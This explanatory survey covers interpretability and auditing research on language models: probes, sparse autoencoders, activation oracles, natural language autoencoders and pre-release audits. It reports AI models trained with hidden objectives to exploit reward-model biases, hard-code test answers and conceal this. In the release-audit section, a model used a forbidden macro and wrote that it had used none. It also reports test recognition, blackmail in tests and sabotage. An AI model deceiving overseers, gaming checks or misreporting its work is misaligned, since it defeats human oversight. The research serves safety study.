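A company that wants to catch harmful requests needs a score for every prompt. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which scores each activation along a direction that developers fit to labelled examples, as researchers did for factuality in Gemma. The direction has to separate harmful from harmless prompts that weren't among those examples, but the developers don't need to understand anything else in the activation.

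In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether dictionary features make better detectors of harmful requests. They trained the detectors on Gemma 2 9B's activations for about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used other datasets and jailbreaks, so a detector that had only learned the wording of the training prompts should have failed.

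The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A detector based on a single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training data. One based on about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

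The team had expected the opposite, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to learn accidental patterns. Part of the problem was that the dictionary missed some information, which mattered most when a detector had to generalise to new kinds of prompt. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions, instead of the original activations, lost 0.048 of AUROC on new kinds of prompt but only 0.002 on familiar ones.

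The dictionary did help the researchers prepare the data. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so one of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. They removed such differences before training the final detectors. The linear probe would presumably have learned these differences too if they had remained, so part of its success is due to the dictionary.

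*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) made a similar comparison on many more datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, dictionary features rarely won, and when they did, it was mainly because many of the labels were wrong. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that most such tests use clean labels and similar data for training and testing, so they may understate how useful dictionaries are in practice. This objection applies less to Google DeepMind's test, which deliberately changed the prompts.

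After these and other disappointing results, Google DeepMind's team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In an online exchange about the decision, Samuel Marks of Anthropic argued that the test reveals little about dictionaries, because even a complete and clear dictionary might not lead to better detectors. Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one in the labels. A probe can fit the labels directly, while a dictionary may contain only the model's concept. Neel Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is important in practice, so a large performance gap counts against dictionaries whichever explanation is right.

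For monitoring, Nanda has the stronger case, since a company can label examples of what it wants to catch. Marks sees more promise where labels can't isolate the problem. A model that tells people the truth and one that tells them what they already believe give the same answers whenever people are right. If the labellers can't tell where people are wrong, no probe can learn the difference from their labels. Marks and colleagues earlier used dictionary features to remove gender from a classifier of professions without labels for gender, but deleting gendered words also worked well on that task.

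Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 can raise too many false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and such a probe catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest. It flags 95 harmful prompts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong.

Deployed systems therefore combine probes with slower checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. Combined with linear probes, this design used one-fortieth of the baseline's computation and refused only 0.05 percent of production traffic.

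Keeping even one concept stable across inputs takes work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes performed poorly when prompts changed from short to long. They needed new probe designs and more varied training data, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. A probe can also fail on an unusual conversation, as when the factuality direction reversed.

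### Searching for an unknown problem

People can only train a probe for a problem they have already thought of. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an unknown problem. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

The model's training text included documents about a fictional study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. To win, a team had to find the objective that connected these behaviors.

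*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and their tools included dictionary features, attempts to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning was also effective, so the result doesn't show that the features were essential.

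Researchers later replaced the teams with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the game 13 percent of the time. The rate rose to 42 percent when the researchers combined findings from many parallel agents.

These agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included the documents about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same weakness in one they trained on general text. It had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. An auditor could have confirmed each habit without learning what connected them. A set of features fixed in advance helps only if it includes the right concept, and an auditor looking for an unknown problem can't know which concept that is.

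AuditBench tests auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues taught the behaviours through example conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses per run. The overall success rates included:

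| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and many varied opening lines forced on the model | 51.6% |
| Chat and many generated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

The three best tools use a second language model to generate many varied inputs so the auditor can compare the outputs, which requires no access to internals. Tools that use internals helped on some of the easier models. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents and then taught not to confess by the weaker of two methods. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the auditing agents slightly worse on average. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

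The agent sometimes failed to use dictionary features that pointed to the problem. In one model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, active features described the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions. On a model sceptical of AI regulation, features about governance led the agent to the right answer in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. With two of the tools that generate inputs, it found the right answer in 15 of 16.

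Some hidden behaviours consist only of a difference in how a model responds to different inputs. One model gave nothing but positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An accurate explanation of any single reply might miss the favouritism, because praise is often appropriate. An auditing agent used a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, and some of the users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The agent needed this comparison to find the behaviour, but it compared outputs rather than internal features.

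Results on AuditBench may not predict how well auditors would do on problems that arise by accident. Its models were deliberately trained to have narrow behaviours, which may leave unusually clear traces inside them. A more capable agent might also make better use of the features.

Auditors can also test a suspicion by strengthening a feature and seeing how the output changes, but features that are easy to describe don't necessarily work well for this. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders and found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between how well descriptions predicted the features' activity and how well the features steered the model. Of two autoencoders picked at random, the one with more predictable features was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The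 correlation disappeared when the researchers selected the features with the largest effects on the next token.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers who retrain a model may want to know which of its concepts changed. Dictionaries learned separately for the old and new versions would be hard to compare, since even two runs on the same activations can find different features. A crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both. It reads the activations of the two versions on the same text and computes a single list of feature activations:

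fᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · x_old + wᵢ · x_new + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds each version's activation from that list with separate directions:

x̂_old = c_old + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ_old

x̂_new = c_new + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ_new

A feature with a long direction in the new version and almost none in the old one looks like a concept that training added. But the sparsity penalty can create this appearance by accident. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the new version and 0.15 in the old one, and the penalty is λ = 0.4 per unit of strength in each version. If the crosscoder gives the feature a strength of c in the old version, that version adds

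(0.15 − c)² + 0.4c

to the loss. This is 0.06 at the correct value, c = 0.15, but only 0.0225 at c = 0. Training therefore sets c to zero, and a concept that merely became stronger appears to be new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and reports many false discoveries of this kind. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features, instead of penalising their strength, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-specific features include some that respond to false information and personal questions, and several related to refusing requests.

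The Jacobian lens does not require a joint dictionary, because its directions are already labelled with words. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realise the danger. The lens listed "WARNING" and "dangerous" while the final version of Claude was still reading the message, but for the version before chat training it listed them only when the model began its reply. Anthropic concludes that the later training gave the model's internal representations the assistant's point of view.

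### Describing activations in ordinary language

Other methods borrow an even larger vocabulary by training a language model to describe activations in free text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about the activations of another copy of the same model. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the method adds an activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

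h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h. The training data had about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the recorded activations. The same oracle can then be asked questions that no one prepared a probe or dictionary for.

Researchers tested oracles on models that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. An oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the oracle identified the hidden instructions a model was following 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. Oracles can also compare versions of a model. When the researchers supplied the difference between activations before and after further training, an oracle helped an agent recognise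 the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice. The oracle did about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

Oracles often give wrong answers, and they don't express uncertainty because they aren't trained to. Even their correct answers can be hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. The answer could then be true of the prompt but reveal nothing about what the model does with it.

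Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on biographies of invented people. They then gave the models only a name and asked an oracle about details that weren't in the prompt, such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14 percent for open models and 35 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the oracles recovered some of the missing information but not most of it.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct source text from an activation and have a separate model answer questions from that text, so readers can inspect the text behind an answer. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the strongest alternative, and up to 9.3 points more of the details.

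Natural language autoencoders learn without questions and answers. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z, and another, the reconstructor, turns z into an estimate of the activation, AR(z). Training lowers the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

The text plays the role of the feature list in a sparse autoencoder. The models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced that share only slightly, so the two models weren't relying on a code hidden in the wording.

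These texts helped where a fixed dictionary had failed. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that used them found the hidden motive in the reward-model game 12 to 15 percent of the time, without access to the training data. Agents without them succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic built the verbalizer from the misaligned model itself, so the verbalizer's information about the fictional study may have come from that model's weights.

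Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the texts produced by four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They found that between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the texts were unsupported or contradicted by the passages the models had been reading. But a different language model could still use the texts to pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. So a text can convey the subject of a passage accurately and still get most of the details wrong.

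A claim that the passage doesn't support may still be correct about the activation, which might contain an association that the passage never mentions. But readers have no direct way to check this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more reliable than those about names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They advise readers to rely on recurring themes instead of individual details.

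Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean fewer false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and Lek and colleagues found that it rose when they repeated the method on three open models. One reason may be that the training target rewards anything that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true.

The target can also fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, each with length 1. If both the activation and the estimate have length 1, the lowest average error is

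2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the directions that fit the description. The description "right or up" has an average of (0.5, 0.5), so the error is 0.59. "Right or left" rules out just as many directions, but its average is zero, and the error stays at 2, the same as with no description. Lek and colleagues trained a version that rewards both kinds of information. It kept most of the gain in useful content and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

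Ordinary language gives readers a shared vocabulary, but the verbalizer may not use a phrase for the same internal state each time. Experiments that edit its descriptions provide some evidence that it does. In one, Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but it could see from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In another experiment, a similar edit to the planned rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

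### Internal tools in release audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

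They also helped researchers judge the safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised the test in 16 percent of runs of a destructive coding test, where the model never mentioned being tested, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. These signs became rarer when the researchers made prompts more realistic. The measurement covers only 50 tokens per transcript, so it is better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognises one. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measurement missed some suspicions that the model had stated openly.

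In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used blackmail, but it sometimes did when researchers suppressed Jacobian lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The original result may therefore overstate how safe the model is when it doesn't treat a scenario as a test.

Anthropic presents these tools as sources of hypotheses to check by other means, and doesn't report that any of them was the deciding factor in whether to release a model. The compute they require also limits their use. A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, which makes it impractical for monitoring at scale.

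Audits still depend heavily on comparing models' behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a human researcher identified all three saboteurs within two hours. The auditor's own summary and average scores revealed only one. Its notes on single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but these signs were lost when it combined thousands of notes, because even the harmless models often misbehaved in other ways.
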